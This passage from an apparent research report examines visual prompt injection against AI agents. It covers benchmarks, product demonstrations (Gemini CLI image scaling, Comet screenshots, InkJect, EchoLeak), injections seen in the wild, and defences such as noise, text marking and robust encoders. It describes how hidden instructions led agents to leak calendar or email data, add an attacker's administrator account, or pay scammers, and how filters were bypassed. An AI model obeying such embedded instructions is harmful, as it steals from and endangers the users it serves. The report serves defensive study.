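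**Leaks of private data.** Three quarters of the cases in *VPI-Bench* (231 of 306) tried to make the agent send private information to an outsider by uploading a file, filling in a form or writing a message. These made up about half of the Messenger and email cases for whole-computer agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the attack in 46% of all Messenger cases and 37% of all email cases. This is fairly strong evidence that words on a screen could make a 2025 agent leak data. None of the studies that altered a single product picture or advert tested for data leaks.

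**False choices.** Altered pictures work best when the attacker only needs the agent to prefer one item, since the agent already has permission to choose and perhaps to pay. Some attacks make a product look like something else to the model. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers altered a picture of an Apple Watch by at most 4/255 so that its internal vectors resembled those of a toy watch made of candy, and most of the models they tested no longer preferred it. This fits the earlier results on commercial models, where pixel changes mainly altered descriptions. One buyer may lose little, but a seller who could divert many agents would gain much more, at the expense of buyers and honest competitors.

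### How close the tests come to ordinary use

The highest success rates for a single picture come from small open models whose weights the attacker had. Han and colleagues also tested agents running on other models. The picture still worked in 81% to 94% of cases on close relatives of the original model, but in only 5% to 24% on models from other families. Chen and colleagues likewise had little success with pixel changes on leading commercial models. The 91.9% rate is thus a reasonable estimate for someone who runs a popular open model at home, but not for a customer of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

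The evidence for leading models comes mainly from tests with readable instructions, and much of it is old. The Claude models in *VPI-Bench* and the models in the pop-up study have had several successors. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 suggest that newer agents remain vulnerable, and that safeguards can considerably change how often attacks succeed between versions.

The simulated pages also differ from real ones. An imitation of Amazon lacks the real site's checks on what sellers may upload and how adverts may behave, and a research browser may lack the warnings and monitoring that a company builds into its own product. Han and colleagues used real websites but swapped the picture inside their own browser, so the websites could not reject or compress it. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies sellers who trick shopping agents into breaking a price limit, assumes that the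 attacker knows the page's layout and describes its setting as a controlled benchmark. The next section covers attacks on live products, which fill some of this gap. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) addresses a different gap by examining what happens when an attacker adjusts to an agent's defences.

Researchers also make sure that the agent encounters the attack. Wu and colleagues started each task on the page with the tampered picture, and Liao and colleagues started some of their tests on a malicious post. This is a sensible way to measure how an agent reacts, because its resistance can't be tested if it never reaches the page. But these tests don't measure how often an agent would come across such a page in normal use.

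Finally, the tests assume that nobody is watching the agent. This fits users who give an agent a job and leave, but not those who follow along or must approve each payment. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a person would easily notice most of their pop-ups and messages and could step in. An altered product photo is harder to notice. In a small study by Dai and colleagues, 30 people compared pairs of screenshots, one with the *MIRAGE* picture and one with a more conspicuous attack, such as a pop-up or a visible instruction. Asked which one looked malicious, they picked the one with the *MIRAGE* picture in 22 of 300 comparisons. This shows that the picture looked less suspicious than the other attacks, but not that people would overlook it on an ordinary page.

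## Demonstrations on products in use

Some researchers attack products that people already use, which have the filters, warnings and image processing that simulations leave out. A successful attack shows that every step can work on one product with one set of settings. But researchers rarely report how many attempts failed, and companies often change their products, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often such attacks would work.

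Most of the cases below come from companies that sell security services or competing products. These companies gain from publicity and have little reason to publish failed attempts. Their findings may still be sound, and Microsoft confirmed one by fixing the flaw.

### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

Many products shrink large images before the model reads them. Reducing a picture from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000 means replacing each block of 16 pixels with a single pixel. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block and discards the other 15, so the smaller picture depends on only about 6% of the original pixels. A person looking at the original mostly sees the discarded pixels, so an attacker who controls the pixels that are kept can show the model a different picture.

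Other methods mix several old pixels into each new one:

new pixel = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the brightness of an old pixel and each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the weights were equal and covered the whole block, the small picture would look much like the large one seen from a distance. Bicubic interpolation, a common method, instead uses 16 old pixels for each new one and gives some much more weight than others. If a picture shrinks to an eighth of its width and height, each new pixel replaces 64 old ones, so a basic version of this method ignores 48 of them.

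This effect is called aliasing. Fine detail turns into a false pattern because the samples are too far apart, which also makes striped shirts shimmer on television. TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* traces the idea of using aliasing against machine learning to a 2020 paper from TU Braunschweig in Germany. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits used it to hide written instructions that became readable only in the smaller picture.

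In the main demonstration, a user gave an ordinary-looking picture to Gemini CLI, a program for using Google's models by typing commands. The program showed no preview, so the user never saw the version that the model received. The model followed instructions hidden in the picture and used Zapier, a service that connects apps, to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address, all without a request for the user's approval.

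The attack needed no user approval because of a setting. According to its documentation, Gemini CLI has a "trust" option that skips all confirmations for a connected service and is off by default. Trail of Bits used the default configuration for connecting Zapier, which turned the option on. A user who connected Zapier in the standard way would therefore have lost the confirmation step, perhaps without realising it.

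Trail of Bits also reports successful image-scaling attacks on five other systems:

- Vertex AI Studio, Google's site for developers
- Gemini's website
- Gemini's programming interface
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI assistant from another company

Vertex AI Studio was especially misleading because it displayed the full-size picture while the model read the smaller one. Trail of Bits describes data theft in detail only for Gemini CLI, so the other results are better evidence that hidden instructions can reach the model than that they can cause harm.

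Products shrink images in different ways, so the researchers had to work out each system's method before they could attack it. An image prepared for one product may therefore fail on another, which makes it harder to attack many people with a single image. Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. It also recommends previews and confirmations, which a later section discusses.

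Researchers hid instructions, not malware, in images that the user supplied to the model. TechRadar wrongly described this in its headline as "hackers are now hiding malware in the images served up by LLMs".

### Faint text in a browser's screenshots

Comet, Perplexity's web browser, has a built-in AI assistant. Users can take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. In October 2025, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib) described how instructions in a picture on the page could take over the assistant. The instructions were so close in colour to their background that a person would be unlikely to notice them.

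In one example, a web page showed a photograph of a yellow wall with wooden shutters, and the user asked the assistant who the author was. According to Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, hidden text made the assistant open the user's Perplexity account page, find their email address, and visit an outside web address that contained it. The site's owner could then read the email address in the server's records.

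The same method could reach more valuable data than an email address. Browsers normally stop one website from reading what another displays, so a page with holiday photos cannot read a bank account open in the next tab. Chaikin and Sahib point out that this protection doesn't help when an assistant moves between sites using the person's own logins.

It is unclear whether Comet's model read the faint text directly from the image. Chaikin and Sahib suspect that separate text-recognition software extracted the words and that the browser then added them to the prompt with the user's question. They could not check because Comet's code is not public. If they are right, the weakness was in how the browser assembled the prompt, and the case shows little about how vision-language models interpret images, although the risk to the user is the same.

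The same post describes an attack on Fellou, another AI browser. Fellou resisted hidden instructions to some extent but treated the visible text of a web page as trustworthy. The user only had to ask it to visit the attacker's page. Fellou then opened the user's Gmail account, read the subject line of the latest email and sent it to the attacker through a web address. This attack used ordinary page text and no image, so it is evidence about AI browsers in general.

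Chaikin and Sahib reported the Comet flaw to Perplexity on 1 October 2025, announced the next day that they would publish it, and published it on 21 October. They had reported a flaw to Fellou on 20 August and published it on the same day as the Comet flaw. Their post includes no reply from either company, and Willison noted that it was unclear whether either had fixed its flaw.

PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that when Perplexity's head of communications said the company had fixed a flaw, he or she meant an attack from August 2025 that used text on a web page, not the screenshot attack. The day after the screenshot attack became public, Perplexity's security team published a post about its defences and acknowledged that prompt injection was still an unsolved problem.

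Perplexity knew about the general danger before Comet's launch, when it hired Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that four prompt injection techniques could extract private information from a user's Gmail account. The auditors attributed this to the assistant's failure to treat outside content as untrusted, and Chaikin and Sahib later gave the same explanation for the screenshot attack.

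Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, a browser company that competes with Perplexity. In *Agentic Browser Security*, their first post about Comet, they wrote that Brave was developing its own browsing agent. Brave therefore benefits if people see Comet as unsafe. But Brave calls the whole category, not just its rivals' products, "inherently dangerous" until the technology improves, and Trail of Bits found similar weaknesses while working for Perplexity.

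### Images in software projects

In July 2026, the security company DeepKeep announced an attack it calls InkJect. The attacker puts a picture with hidden instructions in a public code repository, an online collection of files for a software project. When a developer asks an AI model to work with that repository, the model reads the picture along with the other files.

*Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes a DeepKeep test in which a developer asked for a simple information page on a website. The model made the page but also added a login system with an administrator account for the attacker. If the developer had published the site without noticing, the attacker could have controlled it. This harm differs from malware on the developer's own computer, and it could affect everyone who uses the website.

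DeepKeep hid the instructions by making them almost invisible or by distorting them so that text-recognition software could not read them. The models could still read the text, but security products that use such software to extract and check the words in pictures would have found nothing suspicious.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* that DeepKeep tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, and that all four followed the hidden instructions with both hiding methods. DeepKeep adds that the models would have refused the same instructions as ordinary text. Davison writes that success rates varied between models, but neither article gives the rates or the number of attempts, so readers cannot tell how reliably the attack worked.

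Both articles say that DeepKeep told OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack, but neither includes a response from the companies or reports a fix. DeepKeep's chief technology officer, Yossi Altevet, told Davison that companies need "purpose-built security" at every layer of their models, which is the kind of product DeepKeep sells.

Similar attacks preceded InkJect, so Davison's description of it as "a new class" of vulnerability is an exaggeration. In October 2023, Willison described a picture containing written instructions that made GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model that could read images, ignore the user's request. Clusmann and colleagues had also found that text too faint for people to notice could mislead models about tumours. DeepKeep went further by showing how a coding task can expose the model to such a picture without the developer opening it, and how this can produce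 a working backdoor.

The ASSET Research Group, an academic team, demonstrated a similar attack, Ghostcommit, in the same month. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), the group put instructions in an image file and mentioned the image in AGENTS.md, a text file that tells coding agents how to work on a project. An agent then followed the instructions during a later task. Sood's *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (2026) reports that the attack could expose sensitive data. Ghostcommit makes DeepKeep's claim more plausible, but it does not confirm that an image works as well without a text file directing the agent to it.

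### Pictures that carry data out

An image can also help an attacker without any model reading it. A chat window has to request any web picture it displays, and the picture's address can contain stolen text. The attacker only needs to make a model write such an address, and the chat window will send the data as soon as it tries to display the picture, even if the picture doesn't exist.

The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, discovered it in January 2025, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) later analysed it in detail in *EchoLeak*.

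The attack began when someone outside the company emailed an employee. Later, the employee asked Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieved the email while looking for relevant material. The email contained hidden instructions to take the most sensitive details Copilot had found and include them in the address of a picture. The employee's software then tried to load the picture, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

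Microsoft had three safeguards that should have prevented this. One scanned incoming content for injected instructions, another removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a third allowed images to load only from approved addresses. Aim Labs bypassed all three. The third failed because an approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other addresses on request, which let it pass on the stolen data. The attack did not require Copilot to send emails, which it could not do by itself, so a company that checked only Copilot's tools for ways data could leave would have missed this one.

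Security researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to click on anything. The attack still required the employee to use Copilot in a way that made it retrieve the email, which is a much weaker condition than opening an attachment.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to install anything. Both companies disclosed it on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft said that no attacker had used it. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began removing embedded images and certain links from outside content before Copilot reads it. Aim Security sells security tools for AI products, as Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit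 'EchoLeak'* (2025) mentions, but Microsoft's fix leaves little doubt that the flaw was real.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the "first real-world" attack of its kind. It worked on a real product but had no known victims. The general method was already known. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, wrote that researchers had earlier found similar leaks in a dozen products, where the data was sent out when the user clicked a link.

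EchoLeak used text instructions, so it does not show that a tampered image could have taken over Copilot. But data can leave the same way however the instructions arrive. If hidden text in a picture can make an assistant write a web address containing private data, a chat window that loads outside pictures can send that data to the attacker.

A company can block this route without making its model harder to fool. Two days after EchoLeak became public, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) stated that Gemini does not display pictures from outside addresses, which made the flaw "not applicable" to Gemini. In September 2025, *The Trifecta*, by the security company Tenable, confirmed that Gemini no longer displayed such pictures but also described other flaws that let attackers extract data, which Google has fixed.

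Google's statement covered the Gemini app and Google's office software. Two months later, Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack on Gemini CLI, a separate program. The attack sent calendar data out by email, so blocking outside images would not have stopped it.

The Hacker News' *ChatGPhish Vulnerability Turns ChatGPT Web Summaries Into a Phishing Surface* (2026) describes a flaw that Permiso Security found in ChatGPT's website. When ChatGPT summarised a web page, its site automatically loaded pictures from addresses on that page and displayed the page's links in the answer. An attacker could use this for phishing, since users might trust a link more when it appears in ChatGPT's reply.

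### How the cases compare

| Product and date of publication | Role of the image | Harm shown | Permissions needed | What the user did | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, August 2025 | Instructions appear when software shrinks it | Calendar data emailed to the attacker | Calendar access and email through Zapier, with confirmations off | Uploaded a picture | No fix reported by Trail of Bits |
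| Comet, October 2025 | Faint instructions in a screenshot | Email address sent to an outside site | Control of a browser with the user's logins | Took a screenshot and asked a question | Unclear |
| Fellou, October 2025 | None (visible page text) | Subject of an email sent to an outside site | Control of a browser with the user's logins | Asked the browser to open a page | Unclear |
| GPT and Claude models (InkJect), July 2026 | Hidden instructions in a code repository | Administrator account for the attacker | Reading the repository and writing the site's code | Asked for a web page | No fix reported |
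| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak), June 2025 | Carries data out | Company data sent to the attacker's server | Reading emails and files, and loading pictures | Asked Copilot a question | Yes, in May 2025 |

In every case, the user used the product as intended. Advice to avoid suspicious files would have helped little, because the picture looked harmless, the user never saw the picture or email, or the instructions were on a page the user had no particular reason to distrust.

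The four data leaks fit Willison's lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. InkJect does not, because the model needed no private data to create the attacker's account, only permission to change the website's code. This makes InkJect a practical example of Willison's objection to Meta's guideline.

The cases also cover the four harms unevenly. Data theft has the most evidence, although only the Gemini CLI and Comet attacks delivered instructions in an image and then extracted data. ChatGPhish is relevant to phishing, but it depended on how a website displayed links and pictures, not on a model misreading an image. None of the attacks in the table installed malware on a user's device, so the OpenClaw demonstration is the closest example of that harm.

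## Attacks reported outside research

Criminals have begun to hide instructions for AI systems in web pages and phishing emails, nearly always as text or page code. As of 6 December 2026, none of the reports described below had confirmed that a criminal misled an AI system with a tampered image. However, these reports are not a complete record of crime, and several are based on searches of text alone.

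### Instructions on web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection across 1.2 billion web addresses that the public archive Common Crawl saved in October 2025. They then reviewed the matches to exclude pages that only discussed the subject. This left injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

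Most of these injections were not crimes. In the Common Crawl sample, site owners had put about 80% of the injections on their own pages. Across all sources, 8,894 injections were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense, 4,093 to stop AI companies from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and only 13 to extract secrets.

The researchers also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these injections. Small open models followed the injection in 4.2% of trials and commercial models in 0.6% (five out of 800). The trials tested only summaries, so they don't show whether an agent would have gone on to do something harmful.

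In April 2026, Google reported a similar search of two to three billion pages a month. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the increase may have started from a very small number. A few injections were designed to steal data, and others to delete the user's files. Google thought these simple attempts were unlikely to succeed and attributed most of them to individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

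*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes more clearly criminal examples. One site tried to make agents send $5,000 through PayPal, and another tried to make them buy running shoes. In the team's monitoring data, 14.2% of injections were meant to destroy data and 9.5% to get harmful content past AI moderators. Visible text was the most common way to deliver them (37.8%), whereas Khodayari and colleagues found that almost all injections were invisible to people. The two samples evidently differ a great deal, and Unit 42 doesn't give the size of its sample.

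### Websites that ask agents for money

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported two campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In the first, a website posed as documentation for programming software. The attackers hid text in data meant for search engines and in an off-screen part of the page. This text told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence key and how to pay for it by card or cryptocurrency. The visible page asked for the same payment, so it could cheat human programmers too.

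Zscaler built an agent that could make payments, gave it no spending limit and tested it with 26 models in a closed environment. The agent paid when running on four of the models. It is unclear whether any real agent has paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger sums than the site requested, so they may have come from earlier scams. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the low price might be deliberate, since small payments trigger few fraud alerts and fit within typical agents' spending limits.

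The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told AI systems to treat the fake site as the official one. Two of the 26 models did so in at least one test, but none did when they could compare the fake site with the real one.

Zscaler's tests involved no real money or users, so their results are not the "measurable real-world impact" the company calls them. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report identifies no victim.

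The reports also overlap. The running-shoe site in Unit 42's article is one of the sites that Zscaler linked to the payment scam it described, so adding up the companies' cases would count some attackers twice.

### Instructions in phishing emails

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing campaign that the email security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. The email looked like internal correspondence and had a password-protected attachment that would lead to malware or stolen login details. It also contained hidden instructions that could make an AI assistant describe the message as genuine or urgent when summarising the inbox, so a person who had ignored the email might then open it.

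Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as an urgent task in its summary. An employee who followed the summary would have sent money to the attacker. The four hiding methods that Barracuda saw most often all used text or code. The company did not say how common the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no assistant that followed the instructions. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already described malicious prompts in harmless-looking emails.

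Criminals often write hidden text to fool the software that checks incoming mail, not the recipient's AI assistant. Scholten and Filar (2026) report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection their company, Sublime Security, had seen was an attempt to fool AI security tools. Their example was an email with a fake document link for stealing login details. Text far below the link, after a long blank space, imitated data from a web browser, apparently to distract an AI scanner. Sublime's own scanner flagged the email.

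SC Media describes a fake invoice from September 2025 that carried malware and hidden text written for AI scanners, which described the message as low-risk. A scanner misled by this text would only have let the email through, and the malware still depended on a person opening the attachment.

Some criminals add harmless text to make an email look innocent. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports more than a million phishing attacks that used this tactic. A researcher who had observed a similar tactic told IT Brew, "We did not see it work".

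On 26 October 2026, Sublime Security published a report on an invoice-fraud campaign with prompt injection aimed at AI email agents. If the agents really were the target, this would be a change from the attacks on scanners the company described in June. *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a Sublime product page, lists the campaign but doesn't explain how the criminals delivered the instructions or state whether anyone lost money.

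Counts of suspected prompt injections can easily mislead. Microsoft (2026) searched emails for invisible text characters that can hide instructions for AI. Matches rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day, and stayed high for about three months. But the messages that Microsoft sampled contained no instructions for AI. Criminals had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise them.

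| Case | Where the instructions were | Did an AI system obey? | Was anyone harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda's phishing emails, October 2026 | Hidden text and email code | None reported | No victim named |
| Sublime Security's invoice fraud, October 2026 | Not stated on the product page | Not stated | Not stated |
| Zscaler's payment scam, July 2026 | Page code and off-screen text | 4 of 26 models in Zscaler's test | No confirmed victim |
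| Zscaler's fake DeBank site, July 2026 | Page code and hidden text | 2 of 26 models in Zscaler's test | No confirmed victim |
| Scholten and Filar's phishing email, June 2026 | Text far below the visible message | No, Sublime's scanner flagged it | No victim named |
| Unit 42's scam advert, December 2025 | Text, page code and a drawn area of the page | None confirmed | No victim named |

Everyone who reported a case in this table sells protection against such attacks. Unit 42 writes that criminals are "actively" using prompt injection as a weapon, although it confirms no successful attack on an ad checker, its main example. But companies have also published findings that make the threat look smaller. Microsoft explained that its huge count was not prompt injection, and Sublime Security complained that alarming headlines often feature researchers' demonstrations, not real attacks. Khodayari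 and colleagues, who are mostly academics, concluded that prompt injection on web pages is "not yet a dominant threat".

### The closest case to a tampered image

The scam advert in the last row of the table sold "military glasses" at a fake discount. Its page contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the advert. In one, the page's code drew text on a canvas, an area where a program paints pixels directly. A search of the page's ordinary text would miss these words, but a model given screenshots might read them.

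Another attempt put the instructions in the code of an SVG file, an image format written as code. The instructions did not have to appear in the picture, so a model could read them only if it received the file as text.

Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack fooling a working ad checker. Even if the page had succeeded, it would have been hard to tell whether the canvas or one of the other 23 attempts was responsible.

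### Why image cases are scarce

Criminals may have little need for images because text is easier to use. Anyone who controls a web page can paste a ready-made sentence into its code, and 54 templates account for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. By contrast, Chen and colleagues typically needed several hundred queries to produce an image that made a leading commercial model call a tool. Text also reaches AI systems that don't process images.

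Google's findings support this explanation. The company expects attackers to consider whether an attack is worthwhile, and it saw little use of the data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025. Criminals who rarely copy published text attacks are unlikely to develop new image attacks.

The argument is weaker for simple images, since typing a sentence into a picture takes no special skill. Data Centre Solutions also reports that criminals already deceive people by putting QR codes in documents to disguise malicious web addresses. They could use images against AI systems in a similar way if text-based attacks stopped working.

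The other explanation is that security companies and researchers have not searched images for instructions to AI models. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their search could not detect instructions in pictures and may understate the risk to agents that use screenshots. Google searched for phrases in page text, and Microsoft searched for characters that exist only in text. Microsoft's email filter can take a picture of a message and extract the visible words, but the company reports no search of pictures for instructions to AI models. Such a search could also miss the distorted lettering that DeepKeep used in its demonstration.

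Suppose that a set of pages contains A image attacks and that a search recognises a share d of them. The expected number of finds is

finds = A × d

Khodayari and colleagues found no image attacks, but their search could not detect words inside pictures, so the result doesn't show whether the pages contained any such attacks.

Victims could reveal attacks that scanners miss, but they may not know they were attacked. Someone who receives a false answer may never find out that it is false, and someone who discovers an unwanted payment may not connect it with an image that an agent processed. None of these reports identifies a victim of the text attacks either, although those attacks certainly exist.

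Few image attacks have been reported, probably in part because text attacks are easier. Even the text attacks seen so far are mostly crude, which suggests that attackers have had little need for harder methods. Nobody can tell how much of the shortage this explains without searches that include images.

### Data that could settle the question

Researchers could repeat one of the large web searches with pictures included. They would have to extract the words from each picture, both at full size and after shrinking it, and then check the matches by hand. They would also need to add their own test images to measure d.

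If such a search found nothing in a random sample of n images, the true rate would probably be below

3 / (n × d)

with 95% confidence. For 10 million images and a search that recognises half of all attacks, this is 0.6 per million images. Khodayari and colleagues found text injections on about eight pages per million, so a rate this low would suggest that criminals really do prefer text. If image attacks turned out to be about as common as text attacks, the main problem would be that nobody had looked for them.

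The researchers would have to exclude harmless images, such as screenshots in security articles. Unit 42, for example, included pictures of real injections in its article and began it with a request that AI agents not extract text from them.

Email companies could make a similar comparison by counting how many messages contain instructions for AI models only in their images. AI companies have the most useful data, because they can see both the images their models receive and the tool calls that follow. They could count how often a model takes an action the user did not request soon after reading an image from an outside source. This might also reveal adversarial perturbations, which a text search would miss because they contain no words.

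## Defences that process the image or train the model

A developer who can't tell which images have been tampered with can still try to make tampering less effective. Some defences change the image before the model reads it, some add a warning to the prompt, and others change the model itself. All are meant to lower h, the share of readings in which an image hijacks a susceptible model.

### Noise and compression

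Adding random noise to an image may disrupt an adversarial perturbation while leaving the picture recognisable. JPEG compression may do the same, because it discards fine detail that people barely notice.

Bailey and colleagues tested noise and compression on images that made LLaVA output a malicious link. Images with larger perturbation budgets withstood more noise. The most resistant were square patches designed to work anywhere in a picture, which still worked after high levels of noise and heavy compression. Recognisable objects and pieces of text had emerged in these patches during the search, and the researchers suspect that these features cause the hijacking. People can also still recognise such features through noise. The trial was small, did not measure how much the processing harmed LLaVA's ordinary answers, and used images that the attacker had not designed to survive processing.

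Noise worked better in a later study. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) altered images by up to 8/255 to make LLaVA's captions and answers wrong. Without a defence, its scores fell almost to zero. Adding random noise raised the scores to about the level of models specially trained to resist such attacks, with little loss on untouched images.

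Malik and colleagues explain this by comparing the vectors that the encoder produces. As they added noise, the similarity between an attacked image and its original rose from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. The vectors of untouched images moved much less. An attacked image seems to sit at an unstable point, and noise pushes it back towards the original. Adding noise still helped when the attacker had prepared images to withstand it, but not when the attacker had full knowledge of the defence.

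### Defences against written instructions

Blurring or compressing an image works less well against written instructions, because the model needs to read the rest of the document. Chen and colleagues tested seven simple defences against the images that had produced unwanted tool calls on commercial models. Two degraded the image, one by JPEG compression and the other by halving its resolution and then restoring the original size. Two others added a warning to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

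In the other three, a second model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the text from the image, and the main model received both the text and the image. GPT-5-mini either left out anything that looked like an injected instruction or copied everything. When it copied everything, the researchers put a notice before and after the text to mark it as untrusted.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
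|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Resolution halved and restored | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Warning to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning to call tools only when the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Extracted text, suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| All extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

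No defence worked well on all three models. Halving the resolution nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but the attack still succeeded 57% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In other tests, Gemini followed small or faint lettering almost as often as clear lettering, which would explain why blurring helped it least. Shrinking an image can also reveal hidden instructions, as in the Trail of Bits demonstrations, so a developer who uses this defence needs a resizing method that averages over all the original pixels.

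Removing suspected injections from the extracted text was less effective than keeping all of it and marking it as untrusted, probably because the main model still received the original image containing the injected words. Adding a warning about the image lowered the rate from 19% to 3% on Claude Opus 4.7 and from 46% to 16% on Gemini, so the warnings probably did more than the filtering. Warnings of any kind had much less effect on GPT-5.5.

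Chen and colleagues prepared their attack images on undefended models and did not adjust them to any of these defences, so the results in the table could make the defences look much better than they are. The attacks on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 relied heavily on trial and error. Adding a defence may simply undo some of the benefit of that search, which an attacker could repeat with the defence in place. The study also doesn't report how the defences affected ordinary answers. Halving the resolution of a scanned form, for example, could make its small print unreadable.

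### Training the image encoder to resist small changes

Adversarial training means showing a model tampered examples during training so that it learns to handle them correctly. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use CLIP as their image encoder, and developers can apply adversarial training to that encoder alone.

An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to put tampered photographs in the right category, using the fixed list of categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This distorted the vectors of things that were not on the list. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, avoided labels altogether. For each photograph x, their method, FARE, reduces

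L(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all z with |z − x| ≤ ε

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the new one, and z is any version of the photograph within the perturbation budget ε. At each step, the training program searches for the version whose vectors under φ lie furthest from those φ₀ gives the original photograph. It then adjusts φ to bring them closer. If L(x) reached zero, φ would give every permitted version the same vectors that φ₀ gives the original.

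The new vectors stay close to the old ones, so a developer can replace the encoder without retraining the language model. The extra training took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP.

The researchers tried to make LLaVA output six target sentences, including a false claim about vaccines, a link and a command to send an email. They tested each sentence on 25 photographs. With the original encoder, all 150 attacks succeeded at both 2/255 and 4/255. None succeeded at either level with the encoder trained at 4/255. With the encoder trained at 2/255, 2% of attacks at 4/255 succeeded.

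The robust encoder also protected LLaVA from images prepared on another model. Images made on OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's caption score to 25.5 when both models used the original CLIP. With the encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA scored 108.8 on the same images, close to its score for untouched photographs.

This protection makes ordinary answers worse. LLaVA's caption score on untouched photographs fell from 115.5 to 102.4, and its accuracy on general questions about pictures fell from 74.5% to 68.3%. The largest relative loss was on questions that require reading text in a picture, where accuracy fell from 37.1% to 27.6%. An assistant that reads receipts or screens would lose some of the ability it needs most. LLaVA also became worse at judging whether an object was in a picture. Training at 2/255 reduced performance less, with 31.9% accuracy on the reading questions.

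None of the 150 hidden attacks at 4/255 succeeded once the robust encoder replaced the original, and the paper's abstract states that such attacks by third parties are "no longer possible". However, Malik and colleagues found that attacks on a version of this encoder mostly succeeded again at 8/255. Even at 4/255, attacks that aimed only for a wrong answer reduced LLaVA's average score across four tests from 65.0 to 26.3 with the robust encoder, and from 76.2 to 1.0 with the original.

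### Larger robust encoders

Later researchers tried to improve this trade-off. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) used text to guide training, to improve on both the category-based method and FARE. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) instead tried encoders adversarially trained on a much larger scale.

Malik and colleagues developed the large-scale approach further. They argue that an encoder can become only so robust if its vectors must stay close to CLIP's. Their best encoders had learned without this requirement, from tampered images and matching text from across the web. The researchers then trained the connecting layer and the language model to work with the new vectors. The table gives average scores on two captioning tests and four question-answering tests, with attacks at 8/255.

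| Version of LLaVA | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Questions, no attack | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE encoder, trained at 4/255 | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of the other parts | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

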